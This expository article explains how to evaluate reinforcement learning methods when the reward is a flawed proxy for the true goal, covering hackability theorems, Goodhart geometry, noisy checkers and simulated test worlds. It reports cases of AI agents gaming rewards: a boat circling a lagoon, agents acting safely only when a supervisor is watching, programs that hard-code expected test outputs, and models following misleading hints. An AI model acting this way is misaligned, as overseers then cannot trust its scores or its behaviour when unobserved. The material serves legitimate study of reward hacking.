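# Evaluating reinforcement learning methods when the reward is an imperfect measure of the goal

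## What it means for a reward to be imperfect

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a formula or a judge turns the result into a number called the reward, and the training procedure makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Engineers have used it to build programs that play Go and Atari games, to control robots, and to turn raw language models into assistants that follow instructions. In Go the rules define winning, so the reward can be exactly what the designers want. Elsewhere the reward is usually a stand-in for what they want. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives the example of a recommender system meant to improve its users' well-being. Well-being is hard to measure, so engineers reward clicks or watch time instead.

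Researchers usually judge a training method by how much reward the trained system collects. When the reward is a stand-in for what the designers want, that amount may be good evidence of whether they got it, poor evidence, or badly misleading, and nobody can tell which from the amount alone.

### Two scores for one policy

The video game CoastRunners, in which players race motorboats around a course, illustrates the basic terms of reinforcement learning. At every moment the game is in some *state* (where each boat is, how fast it is moving, which targets are standing), and the player picks an *action*, such as turning left. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions from states. In modern systems it is a neural network, and its choices may be partly random. One run through the game is an *episode*. The *reward* is the number the player receives at each step, and the *return* is the total over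 the episode, sometimes with later rewards discounted so that they count for less. *Part 1* of OpenAI's introduction to the field gives these standard definitions.

Chance enters both the game and the policy, so a single episode is weak evidence. What reinforcement learning tries to maximise is the expected return: the average over all the episodes a policy could produce, weighted by how probable each one is. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, write it in a form that works for any reward function r:

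J_r(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ·r(s₁, a₁) + γ²·r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here π is the policy, s and a are the state and action at each step, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The formula gives the expected score, J_R(π), when it uses the flawed training reward R, and the expected true performance, J_R*(π), when it uses R*, the reward that would express exactly what the designer wants. Both use the same policy and episodes but different rewards.

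CoastRunners is another well-known case in which the two quantities diverge. Most people take the goal to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of everyone else, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company trained on those points. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. If the human average is set at 100, J_R for this policy is 120. If R* is 1 for finishing and 0 otherwise, J_R* is 0 for a boat that stays in the lagoon.

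A reward is imperfect when it ranks behaviour differently from the true objective. Its scale doesn't matter, because doubling every reward doubles every score and leaves the policies in the same order. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise calls a reward misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true objective's ordering of outputs. Pan and colleagues sort such failures into three kinds, which they illustrate with road traffic. Suppose a city wants short commutes and little hard acceleration, because acceleration adds to emissions. A reward can include both aims but give acceleration too little weight. It can use a different quantity from the intended one, such as the average speed of cars instead of the average commute. Or it can cover too small an area, for instance by measuring speed only on the highways, which pushes congestion into local streets.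 CoastRunners is an example of the second kind, because it rewards points instead of finishing the race.

### One reward, three jobs

OpenAI used the points in CoastRunners for more than training. It had included the game in an internal benchmark for measuring reinforcement learning systems on racing games, assuming that points reflected finishing the race. A ranking by points would have placed the boat in the lagoon above one that completed the course normally.

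A training run produces many saved copies of the policy, called checkpoints, and engineers usually try several settings, such as different network sizes. Before reporting results, they have to choose which checkpoint and settings to keep, and they often use the training reward to do so. In that case, they use the same measure to train the policy, select the final version, and report how good that version is.

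A little algebra shows why an error common to all three jobs stays hidden. Put R and R* on the same scale and call the difference between them E, so that R = R* + E. Expected return is a sum, and therefore

J_R(π) = J_R*(π) + J_E(π)

The score is the sum of true performance and error, and training raises it through whichever of the two is easier to increase. Suppose an early checkpoint has a true performance of 60 and an error of 5, for a score of 65, while a late one has a true performance of 40 and an error of 45, for a score of 85. Training moves the policy from the first to the second because the score is higher, and checkpoint selection keeps the second for the same reason. Readers of the reported scores see a gain of 20 points, although true performance has fallen by a third. The scores would have been the same if true performance had risen from 60 to 80 and the error had stayed at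 5.

The standard precautions do not reveal errors in the reward, because they all evaluate J_R. Running more episodes makes the estimate of J_R more precise, repeating the whole run with new random seeds shows whether the result was due to chance, and testing on held-out tasks shows whether it holds up on new ones. Errors in the reward show up only when training, selection or reporting uses a measurement that is wrong in different ways. Such a measurement is easiest to add at reporting, which involves only finished systems. Selection requires it for every checkpoint under consideration, and training requires it for every episode, which is usually why the designers settled for a stand-in.

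An *imperfect test* is an evaluation that scores a trained system by R. An *ideal test* scores it by R*, whichever reward the training used. Pan and colleagues ran ideal tests on agents trained on a proxy, which they could do because they had specified both the proxy and the true reward for simulated environments. Outside such environments, R* is available only through laborious checking, or not at all. A *rank reversal* occurs when the two tests rank methods in opposite orders. For example, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that looks less capable than ordinary reinforcement learning by the measured reward but does much better on the ground truth.

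### Ways of pushing a score up, and of measuring the push

*Policy-gradient training* changes the policy itself by adjusting its parameters, the numbers its behaviour depends on. It runs some episodes, then shifts the parameters to make actions followed by better-than-average returns more probable and other actions less probable. It repeats this many times.

*Best-of-n sampling* draws n answers to the same prompt from the starting policy, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest reward, without changing the policy's parameters. With n equal to 1, this is the same as sampling from the starting policy. Increasing n raises the reward of the returned answer on average.

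The scores in either case may come from a *learned reward model*, which is central to the methods that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes. Developers collect human judgements, typically choices between two answers to the same prompt, and train a neural network to predict them. The network's predictions then serve as R for large numbers of answers that no person reads.

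*KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far a new policy π has moved from the starting policy π₀. Draw an output y from the new policy, take the logarithm of how much more probable the new policy makes it than the old one did, and average over many outputs:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[ log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ], with y drawn from π

The result is zero when the two policies are the same, and it grows as the new policy favours outputs that the old one rarely produced. Researchers treat it as a distance, although it is not strictly one, because swapping the two policies generally changes the result.

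Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the common formula for the KL divergence between best-of-n and the starting policy, log n − (n − 1)/n, is only an upper bound. In their example, the starting policy gives a good answer, worth 1, half the time and a bad answer, worth 0, the other half. Best-of-4 returns the bad answer only if all four draws are bad, which has probability 1/16. The true divergence is then about 0.46, while the formula gives 0.64. At n = 100 the formula gives 3.6, but the true divergence levels off at about 0.69 because the policy already returns the good answer almost every time and can hardly change further. The formula is close to the true value when every individual output is very improbable and n is modest, as is often the case with long texts.

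*Optimisation pressure* means how hard a method searches for high reward. Researchers measure it by the number of samples n in best-of-n, the number of training steps, or the KL divergence from the initial policy. Plotting best-of-n and policy-gradient training against the same KL axis can make the comparison unfair, because the formula for best-of-n's KL divergence sometimes overstates how far the policy has moved.

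### Reward hacking, overfitting and incompetence

Poor true performance has several possible causes, and they call for different repairs.

Farquhar and colleagues define *reward hacking* as achieving a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it, so J_R is high and J_R* is low. Definitions differ in what they compare these values with. Opryshko and colleagues look at a single update to the policy and call it hacking if J_R rises while J_R* falls. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compares the optimised policy with a base policy, such as typical human driving, and calls the result hacking only if true performance ends up below that of the base policy. Suppose the base policy has a true performance of 50, and training raises this to 70 but then lowers it to 60 while the score keeps climbing. The fall from 70 to 60 is hacking under the update-by-update definition but not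 under the base-policy definition, since 60 is still better than 50. Both comparisons are useful to an evaluator, because the fall from 70 indicates when the run should have stopped and the gain over 50 indicates whether it was worth starting.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) defines a related property that belongs to a pair of reward functions, the proxy and the true reward, rather than to a single policy. The pair is hackable if raising the proxy could ever lower true performance. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that knowing a pair is hackable does not tell us whether the policy that training produced is good or bad.

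*Overfitting* is a failure to generalise. The policy scores well on the tasks it trained on and badly on new ones, and the drop is visible in R itself. Lambert contrasts this with over-optimisation of a proxy, where the reward model's scores improve even on validation data but stop tracking the real goal, user satisfaction. He classes that as a measurement problem. *Incompetence* means that the policy has not learned to do the task and scores badly by any standard.

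| Cause of poor true performance | J_R on training tasks | J_R on new tasks | J_R* on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | High | High | Low |
| Overfitting | High | Low | Low |
| Incompetence | Low | Low | Low |

An evaluator who has only the last column cannot tell the rows apart, and one who has only the middle two will mistake hacking for success. Mistaking hacking for incompetence is also harmful, because the obvious response to incompetence is more training or a bigger model, and Pan and colleagues found that more capable agents often reached a higher proxy reward and a lower true one.

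Real cases do not always fit one row. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes how a flawed reward can do harm without any hacking. Suppose a policy starts out giving a poor answer more often than the best one, and R scores the poor answer above the policy's current average but below the best answer. Policy-gradient training can then reinforce the poor answer because it beats the average, and training may stall there before the policy improves. This is slow learning rather than hacking, because R still scores the best answer higher. But someone who stops the run during the stall will see a mediocre score and poor true performance, and is likely to blame the training method for a problem the reward caused.

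Anyone choosing between training methods under a flawed reward therefore has to answer three questions. When does a high score on R also mean a high score on R*? What kind of test would reveal that it doesn't? Which method performs best under an ideal test, and which under an imperfect one? The last comparison includes methods that skip intermediate steps because the metric gives no credit for them.

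## When a high score on a flawed reward carries over to the true objective

Raising a policy's score on R can never lower its true performance as long as R and R* never rank two policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Krueger built their definition on this condition. Two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

J_R(π) < J_R(π′) and J_R*(π) > J_R*(π′)

A proxy reward R and the true reward are *hackable* if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the score under R and lowers true performance. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*. They can be unhackable even if R gives two policies the same score when one of them is better. Whether a pair of rewards is hackable also depends heavily on which policies the system could adopt.

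### A cleaning robot, with and without chance

Skalse and Krueger's example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose its owner values the clean rooms at 1, 1.5 and 2, while the proxy gives one point for each. In the last column of the table, the clean kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2.

| Rooms cleaned | Proxy | True value, kitchen worth 2 | True value, kitchen worth 3 |
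|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| All three | 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

If the kitchen is worth 2, any two rooms are worth more than any single room, so the proxy scores some unequal outcomes as equal but never ranks a worse outcome above a better one. If the kitchen is worth 3, cleaning it alone is worth more than cleaning the attic and bedroom together, so a robot that switches from the kitchen to the other two rooms doubles its proxy score but does a worse job.

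If the attic, bedroom and kitchen matter equally, a proxy reward that ignores one room is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks the attic above the bedroom and kitchen combined. As a rule of thumb, a designer can leave out details if, together, they matter no more than any single thing the reward includes.

So far the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, which gives it eight policies, including doing nothing. If it can also choose at random whether to clean a room, even the safe proxy fails. In the version where the kitchen is worth 2, a robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 1 on the proxy and has a true value of 2. A robot that always cleans the attic, and also cleans the bedroom one day in ten, has a higher proxy score of 1.1 but a lower true value of 1.15.

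Skalse and Krueger proved that, in every environment with finitely many states and actions, two rewards are unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. The proof uses the fact that expected return is linear in a policy's *visit counts*, which measure how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The expected return is each reward multiplied by its visit count, summed over all states and actions.

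If each policy is a point on a map, with the score on the flawed reward R rising steadily to the north and true performance R* rising steadily to the north-east, then moving west-north-west raises R and lowers R*. A direction like this exists unless R and R* rise in exactly the same direction or one of them is flat. Moving this way requires only a small region that extends in every direction, so it remains possible even when the policies are restricted to those that score nearly the maximum on R, or to those that are almost deterministic.

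For a finite list of policies, by contrast, a proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent to R* almost always exists. Gradually rotating the true reward until two policies tie, just before their ranking would reverse, produces one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small oversight in the original theorem, which fails if the visit counts of all the policies lie on one straight line. An evaluator who compares five finished systems has a finite list and needs R to rank only those five correctly. But the theorem guarantees only that some suitable proxy exists, and the R that the engineers used may not be one.

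Even with a correct reward, the same problem can arise if the system trains in an inaccurate simulator. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the same definition to two models of an environment, with the reward held fixed. If policies may change their behaviour over time, any two models that rank policies differently will put some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless all policies score equally under one of the models. For finite lists of policies, the conditions that guarantee a safe proxy reward are not enough to guarantee a safe simulator.

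Almost every proxy in use is hackable under Skalse and Krueger's definition, so the label is of limited use to an evaluator. They call the definition arguably too strict. It applies whenever the proxy and the true objective rank two policies in opposite orders, even if training would never reach those policies. For example, a dishwashing robot could in principle solve climate change while scoring badly on dishes. To predict whether training will lower true performance, an evaluator has to know which policies the robot or other agent will pass through during training.

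### Why true performance rises and then falls

Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically how this happens. It treats a policy's visit counts as the coordinates of a point, η. The points for all policies fill a *polytope*, a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. Each reward is a direction in the same space, and training on a reward R moves η towards points with higher R.

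The behavior of a delivery robot with two activities can be drawn in two dimensions. Each delivery takes 15 minutes and each check for damaged parcels takes 7.5 minutes, so deliveries per hour plus half the checks per hour cannot exceed four. The proxy R counts deliveries. The table shows the course of training for two possible true objectives, both of which reward checks as well as deliveries.

| Stage of training | Checks per hour | Deliveries per hour (score on R) | R* if a check is worth 1 delivery | R* if a check is worth ¼ delivery |
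|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with half of each hour idle | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| No idle time left | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3.5 |
| End of training | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

At first the robot has time to spare, so training can move the policy straight in the direction of R. Both versions of true performance rise, as they must whenever R and R* point less than 90 degrees apart. Once the hour is full, the policy has reached a face of the polytope. Training can then raise R only by moving the policy along that face, giving up two checks for each extra delivery. If a check is worth more than half a delivery, true performance falls while R keeps rising.

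According to Karwowski and colleagues, true performance can fall along a face when the angle between R and R* is larger than the angle between R and the line perpendicular to that face. For the delivery robot, the second angle is about 27 degrees. If the true objective values a check as much as a delivery, R* is 45 degrees from R, which exceeds this threshold. The angle is only 14 degrees if a check is worth a quarter of a delivery.

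Real problems have many more dimensions, and the training path reaches one face after another. At each face, the path bends further from the direction of R, so the same change in behaviour raises the score by less. Falls in true performance therefore become more likely as optimisation pressure increases.

Karwowski and colleagues generated 30,400 cases from small artificial environments, including grids, trees and random transition tables, with randomly drawn true and proxy rewards. True performance rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of them. This figure is not an estimate of the risk for an engineered reward, whose errors are not random draws. Earlier experiments had measured the same rise and fall with learned reward models.

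The geometry also yields a rule for stopping early. Let θ be the largest angle that the designer believes could separate R from R*. Stop at the first policy π_i for which

[ J_R(π_{i+1}) − J_R(π_i) ] / ‖η_{i+1} − η_i‖ < sin θ · ‖R‖

The left side is the score gained by the next step, divided by how far that step changes behaviour. On the right, ‖R‖ is the length of the reward vector after removing any part that doesn't affect how policies compare. The paper's pseudocode prints the inequality the wrong way round. For the delivery robot, ‖R‖ is 1. Filling the idle time gains 2 deliveries over a distance of 2, a ratio of 1. Giving up checks gains 1 delivery over a distance of about 2.24, a ratio of 0.45. With θ at 45 degrees, the right side is 0.71, so training stops before the robot gives up its checks. With θ at 14 degrees, the right side is 0.24, so training continues to the end.

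To use the rule, a designer needs the visit counts, which are hard to estimate in large environments, and a reliable upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward, which nobody has written down. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of true performance, or from the amount of data used to learn the reward. The guarantee no longer holds if the chosen θ is smaller than the actual angle.

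Stopping early can also forgo gains in the true objective. Suppose the owner actually finds checks a nuisance, and each one cancels the value of one delivery. This objective also lies 45 degrees from R, so the rule stops training at the same point, with a true value of 1, although further training would have raised it to 4. In the experiments, early stopping prevented every fall, but it gave up between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the type of environment.

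### Correlation on ordinary behaviour

Designers rarely know the angle between R and R*, but they can often check whether the two rewards agree on the behaviour of an existing system. *Correlated Proxies* starts from this kind of evidence. It defines hacking only for proxies that have a positive correlation, ρ, with R* over the states and actions that a base policy visits, and it requires true performance to end up below that of the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition is less strict than Skalse and Krueger's.

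Even an almost perfect correlation between R and R* does not rule out reward hacking. Suppose R and R* agree exactly on a base policy's ordinary answers, with scores that have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Once in a million answers, the policy uses a trick that scores +10 on R and −10 on R*. The correlation across all its answers is about 0.9998, but a policy optimised for R will use the trick every time and score −10 on R*.

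The correlation does become informative when combined with a limit on how far the policy moves. *Correlated Proxies* proves a bound of the form

gain on R* ≥ (1/ρ) · [ gain on R − √( (1 − ρ²) · χ² ) ]

with both gains in standard deviations under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², takes the ratio of how often the new and old policies do something, subtracts 1, squares the result, and averages over the old policy's behaviour. The bound follows from splitting R into a part proportional to R* and a remainder uncorrelated with it. A new policy can exploit the remainder only by moving away from the base policy, and χ² limits how much it can gain by doing so.

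For the policy that always produces the trick, χ² is about a million. The square-root term is 20 and the gain on R is 10, so the guaranteed gain on R* is −10, which is also the actual gain. The KL divergence of the same policy is only 13.8, because KL grows with the logarithm of how rare the behaviour was. A limit on KL may therefore permit behaviour that a limit on χ² would exclude.

*Correlated Proxies* also tests a penalty based on this idea in four realistic settings, including training from human feedback, and reports less reward hacking. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* points out that the method optimises one fixed proxy and gives no strong guarantee for other proxies with the same correlation. The paper proposes training against the worst of these proxies instead.

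### Errors that help and errors that do nothing

All of these results treat a departure from R* as a danger. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* examines what policy-gradient training actually does with an error, and finds that many are harmless and a few speed learning up. In its simplest model, the tendency to give answer y changes at the rate

π(y) · [ r(y) − V ]

where π(y) is the current probability of the answer, r(y) its reward, and V the policy's current average reward. An answer gains ground if its reward is above average, and it gains faster if it is already common.

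The paper's illustration has a best answer worth 1, a mediocre answer worth 0.8, and bad answers worth −1. Suppose the policy starts by giving the best answer 1 percent of the time and the mediocre one 30 percent. The average reward is then −0.44. The formula gives a rate of 0.014 for the best answer and 0.37 for the mediocre one, which is about 26 times as high. Even the correct reward can therefore cause the kind of stall described earlier, and the stall can last a very long time. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, only the best answer is above average, and training moves directly towards it.

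This helpful proxy is hackable. A policy that always gives the mediocre answer has a proxy score of −1 and a true value of 0.8, while a policy that gives the best answer 10 percent of the time and bad answers otherwise gets −0.8 on both, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. A reward that reverses rankings can therefore still lead training to a better policy sooner than R* itself would. The paper also points out that errors that preserve the order of policies can slow learning.

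Two kinds of reward error usually have little effect. An answer whose reward is wrong but still below the policy's starting average generally doesn't become more likely, unless it closely resembles well-rewarded answers and so benefits from the updates that favor them. Errors on answers that are very improbable at the start also have a negligible effect. This is consistent with the one-in-a-million trick because the amount of training differs. The starting probability needed to guarantee a negligible effect shrinks exponentially as the run gets longer, so a loophole that is irrelevant in a short run can be decisive in a long one. If rewards differ by at most 2, answer features have length 1, and the tolerance is one percentage point in the policy's probabilities, the starting probability must be below about one in 2 million for a run of length 1, and below one in 48 billion for a run of length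 2.

The proofs assume a single prompt, a simple type of policy and exact gradients, but experiments on language models support parts of the account. In one, Qwen3-1.7B had to satisfy two formatting constraints. The model sometimes learned only the easier constraint when it received half a point for each, whereas it learned both when rewarded only for satisfying both. In some other cases, partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

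In another experiment, four language models were trained with 13 reward models. Reward models are usually judged by how often they rank the better answer first. Adjusting this measure for harmless errors usually made it better at predicting how much the language model would improve, but the rank correlation stayed below 0.4, where 1 would mean the order was predicted perfectly.

### When a noisy checker changes the outcome

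Many language models train on mathematics and programming problems for which an automatic checker, such as a set of unit tests, marks each answer right or wrong. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) asked whether the checker's mistakes only slow learning or also change its final result. In their analysis, the outcome depends on *Youden's index* (Y), which is the share of correct answers the checker passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes. A perfect checker has Y = 1, and one that marks at random has Y = 0.

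Let p be the probability of a wrong answer, η the learning rate, and σ(p) the standard deviation of the marks. Under GRPO, a common training method that compares several answers to the same prompt, p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η · ( Y / σ(p) ) · p² (1 − p)²

Everything after the minus sign is positive except possibly Y. If Y is above 0, accuracy climbs towards 100 percent, however noisy the checker. At 0 there is no systematic change, and below 0 wrong answers come to dominate. Rad and colleagues confirmed this boundary by adding artificial errors to the checker while training a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, to write Python. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when Y was positive and fell when it was negative.

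They estimate that a checker with Y = 0.5 requires roughly twice as many training steps as a perfect one. Their formulas for late training imply a much larger slowdown if the checker also rejects some correct answers. With a checker that passes 90 percent of correct answers and 40 percent of wrong ones, reaching an error rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30 times as long.

The reassuring part of the result depends on Y, the pass rate of correct programs minus that of wrong ones, staying positive. Suppose that 5 percent of a model's wrong programs hard-code the expected outputs and always pass, that all other wrong programs fail, and that correct programs pass 90 percent of the time. At first Y is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. Training removes the wrong programs that fail, so the hard-coded ones make up a growing share of the wrong programs that remain. Once they are the only wrong programs left, Y is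 0.90 − 1 = −0.10, and they begin to displace the correct ones. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that error rates may drift during training, in which case their equation gives only the direction of learning at a given moment.

Random errors are a poor substitute for real ones in an experiment. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) flips test results at random, redrawing the errors each time a prompt comes up, and says its controlled experiments do not cover persistent blind spots. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes real-world noise as often systematic, though it attributes the noise more to wrong reference answers than to faulty checkers, which engineers can often fix. An evaluator who knows only a checker's average error rate cannot tell whether more training will overcome the errors or exploit them.

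### How bad the result can be

Hackability theorems show that true performance may fall, but not by how much. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* measures the fall against two reference points. *Baseline value* is the value of the world if nobody deploys the system. *Orthogonal value* is the value of a world that develops without any relation to what people want, as if the benefits of past and continuing human effort had vanished. Performance is catastrophic to degree d, between 0 and 1, if it has fallen at least a fraction d of the way from baseline to orthogonal value.

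The paper's worked example is a 48-by-48 grid with one place that people want to be near and one they want to avoid. The baseline value is 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. About 4.1 of the baseline value comes from the favourable starting position and 3.7 from the improvements people would go on to make. A system that achieves 7 has done slight harm, and one that achieves 3.9 has undone half of the benefit. Most theoretical results give only the distance from the best possible policy, which doesn't distinguish a helpful system that falls short of the best from one that makes things worse.

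*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a lower bound on how much information about R* a proxy must contain to keep a highly capable system out of the catastrophic range. The bound is the product of two factors. The first grows as safe outcomes become rarer among all possible outcomes. The second is 1 divided by the chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. This factor arises because the agent may be unable to reach a given safe outcome, so the reward must also identify alternatives.

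The size of the bound depends heavily on its inputs. With a safety threshold of 0.5, a corresponding figure of 0.01 for optimising an unrelated reward, and a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a given outcome, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, which is not much data. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive amount from an informal example of a coding agent, where describing one outcome might take terabytes and a safe reward might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows its environment and maximises R perfectly, and that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another. A second version lets the agent generalise within groups of similar outcomes but not between them.

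Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. However little information a proxy is allowed to contain, some proxy, optimised to some limited degree, does better than acting without any information, provided the available uninformed policies are not all equally good. The theorem does not specify that degree. Both results show that the risk depends partly on optimisation pressure, so a reward that has worked well with a weak optimiser may be dangerous with a strong one.

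### What a proxy score can support

A high score on the proxy reward R shows that training found policies that R rewards. This is enough to compare methods fairly if the whole aim is to collect R. To conclude anything about the true objective R*, an evaluator also needs to know something about how the two rewards are related.

A lead on the flawed reward R can carry over to the true objective R* if the size of the error has a known limit. If R and R* are on the same scale and never differ by more than 5 points on any episode, a method that leads by more than 10 points on R must also lead on R*, because the error can add at most 5 points to its score and take at most 5 from its rival's. Such limits are rarely available where reward hacking is a concern, because a loophole is a place where the error is large.

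Karwowski and colleagues prove another condition, based on geometry. System B is at least as good as system A under every true objective within an angle θ of R exactly when B's lead on R, divided by the distance between the two systems' visit counts, is at least sin θ · ‖R‖. For the delivery robot, using the idle time for deliveries is an improvement under any objective within 90 degrees of R, but dropping the checks is guaranteed to be an improvement only within 27 degrees.

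A lower score is no more conclusive than a higher one, since a system that doesn't exploit a loophole will score below one that does. A lead is also more trustworthy when the systems being compared behave similarly. Neighbouring checkpoints usually do, so a two-point lead between them can be strong evidence of progress. The same lead between two training methods may mean very little if their systems behave quite differently.

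## Building simulated tests in which the true objective is known

In a simulator, evaluators can define the true objective themselves. They program two reward functions for the same world, the flawed reward R and the true objective R*. They then train a system only on R and score it on both, using the R* score as an ideal test.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) implements this procedure as a set of small test worlds. Each is a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells in which an agent moves up, down, left or right. An episode lasts at most 100 steps. The agent loses 1 point per step and, in worlds that have a goal, usually gains 50 for reaching it. The agent never observes R*, which Leike and colleagues call the performance function. In some of the worlds, R and R* are identical and the agent faces a different difficulty, such as a lava lake that shifts between training and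 testing. These worlds are useful as controls because an agent that fails in them has some problem other than a flawed reward.

In the Absent Supervisor world, the agent can reach the goal by a short route across a marked tile or a longer route around it. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether it is there. R deducts 30 points for stepping on the tile only when the supervisor is present, while R* always deducts them. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) gives the long route's value as 41 points and the short route's as 47 before any deduction. These values give the following averages for four simple policies.

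| Policy | R | R* |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the long route | 41 | 41 |
| Always take the short route | 32 | 17 |
| Take the short route only when unsupervised | 44 | 29 |
| Never reach the tile or the goal | −100 | −100 |

The policy that behaves well only under supervision scores highest on R. It scores 3 points higher than the safe policy on R but 12 points lower on R*.

The last row shows that an agent that does nothing, though harmless, can score lower on R* than one that reaches the goal unsafely. Leike and colleagues admit this is counter-intuitive, but they accept it because R* has to express everything the designer wants, including completing the task. A low R* score therefore doesn't prove harm, and an evaluator who wants to know how often the agent crossed the tile should count the crossings separately.

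Leike and colleagues trained two standard agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world. In Absent Supervisor and three other worlds, both agents earned high reward (R) but did poorly on the true objective (R*). In Boat Race, a simplified version of CoastRunners, they moved back and forth over one arrow tile, which earns as much reward as driving laps. In another world, they put a bucket over their heads, which made every tomato plant look watered.

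Keeping R* out of training also means keeping it out of tuning and checkpoint selection. Leike and colleagues say that agents trained using the performance function would not be progress. They also dropped the worst-performing quarter of their runs before averaging. Anyone who does this should report which score they used to choose the runs, because dropping those with low R can remove agents that pursue the true objective instead of exploiting flaws in R.

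The procedure also works without a grid. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) applied it to multiple-choice questions by adding a hint towards a wrong answer to half of them. R rewards the hinted answer when there is a hint and the correct answer otherwise, while R* always rewards the correct answer. A model that knows every answer scores 0.5 on R and 1 on R* if it answers honestly, and 1 on R and 0.5 on R* if it follows the hints.

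### Choosing a believable flaw

A test is informative only if the flaw in its reward is believable. If R were R* with the sign reversed, training would ruin true performance, but nobody would choose that reward. *Correlated Proxies* requires R to correlate positively with R* under a base policy, which is a useful standard for judging whether a flaw is believable. In its traffic simulator, average speed meets this standard as a stand-in for commute time, because faster traffic goes with shorter commutes under human-like driving.

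Pan and colleagues built nine flawed rewards for simulators of road traffic, pandemic policy and insulin dosing, and for the Atari game Riverraid. They based the flaws on the three kinds of error described earlier: wrong weights, wrong concept and wrong scope. All three errors appear in the traffic simulator, where the true objective is to keep commutes short and driving smooth.

| Kind of flaw | Traffic reward | Did true reward fall? |
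|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes, abruptly |
| Wrong concept | Average speed instead of commute time | Yes, abruptly |
| Wrong scope | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes, abruptly |

The speed reward failed on a highway where the policy controls a car that has to merge from a ramp. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger ones learned to stop the car on the ramp. Suppose there are 19 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges, all 20 travel at 20 metres per second. If it stops, the other 19 travel at 25 and the average over all 20 is 23.75, so the reward is higher even though the stopped car never reaches its destination.

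Five of the nine flawed rewards led to lower true reward as the networks grew. In four of these cases, the true reward dropped abruptly when behaviour changed at some network size, and smaller networks had shown little sign of the change. An evaluator who tests a reward only with a small network could therefore approve a reward that fails badly with a larger network.

Training length is another kind of optimisation pressure to vary, besides network size. Pan and colleagues class as harmless a Riverraid reward that underweights smooth movement, but when they trained an agent on such a reward for longer, true performance rose and then fell. The direction of the capability trend may also depend on the task, since *SpecBench* (2026) found smaller gaps for stronger models when it used hidden tests to check code.

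A believable flaw in the reward can still do harm. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between R and R* for policies early in training and for the best-scoring policies later on. The correlation was positive in most cases, including some where reward hacking occurred. The only negative correlation they found came from using speed in place of commute time, and *Correlated Proxies* found a positive one for the same pair under human-like driving. Because the correlation depends on the policy that generates the data, an evaluator should report which policy was used.

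### Trying hand-written policies first

Before training, an evaluator can check whether exploiting the flaw would earn the agent more reward. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) does this for a robot on a 5-by-5 grid with four patches of dirt and one disposal bin. The robot can vacuum up a patch and carry it to the bin, or it can cover the patch with a rug. R counts the cells that a cheap sensor does not register as dirty, and R* counts deliveries to the bin.

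Osei wrote one policy that covers any dirt it stands on and another that always delivers dirt to the bin, and ran both on 20 random layouts.

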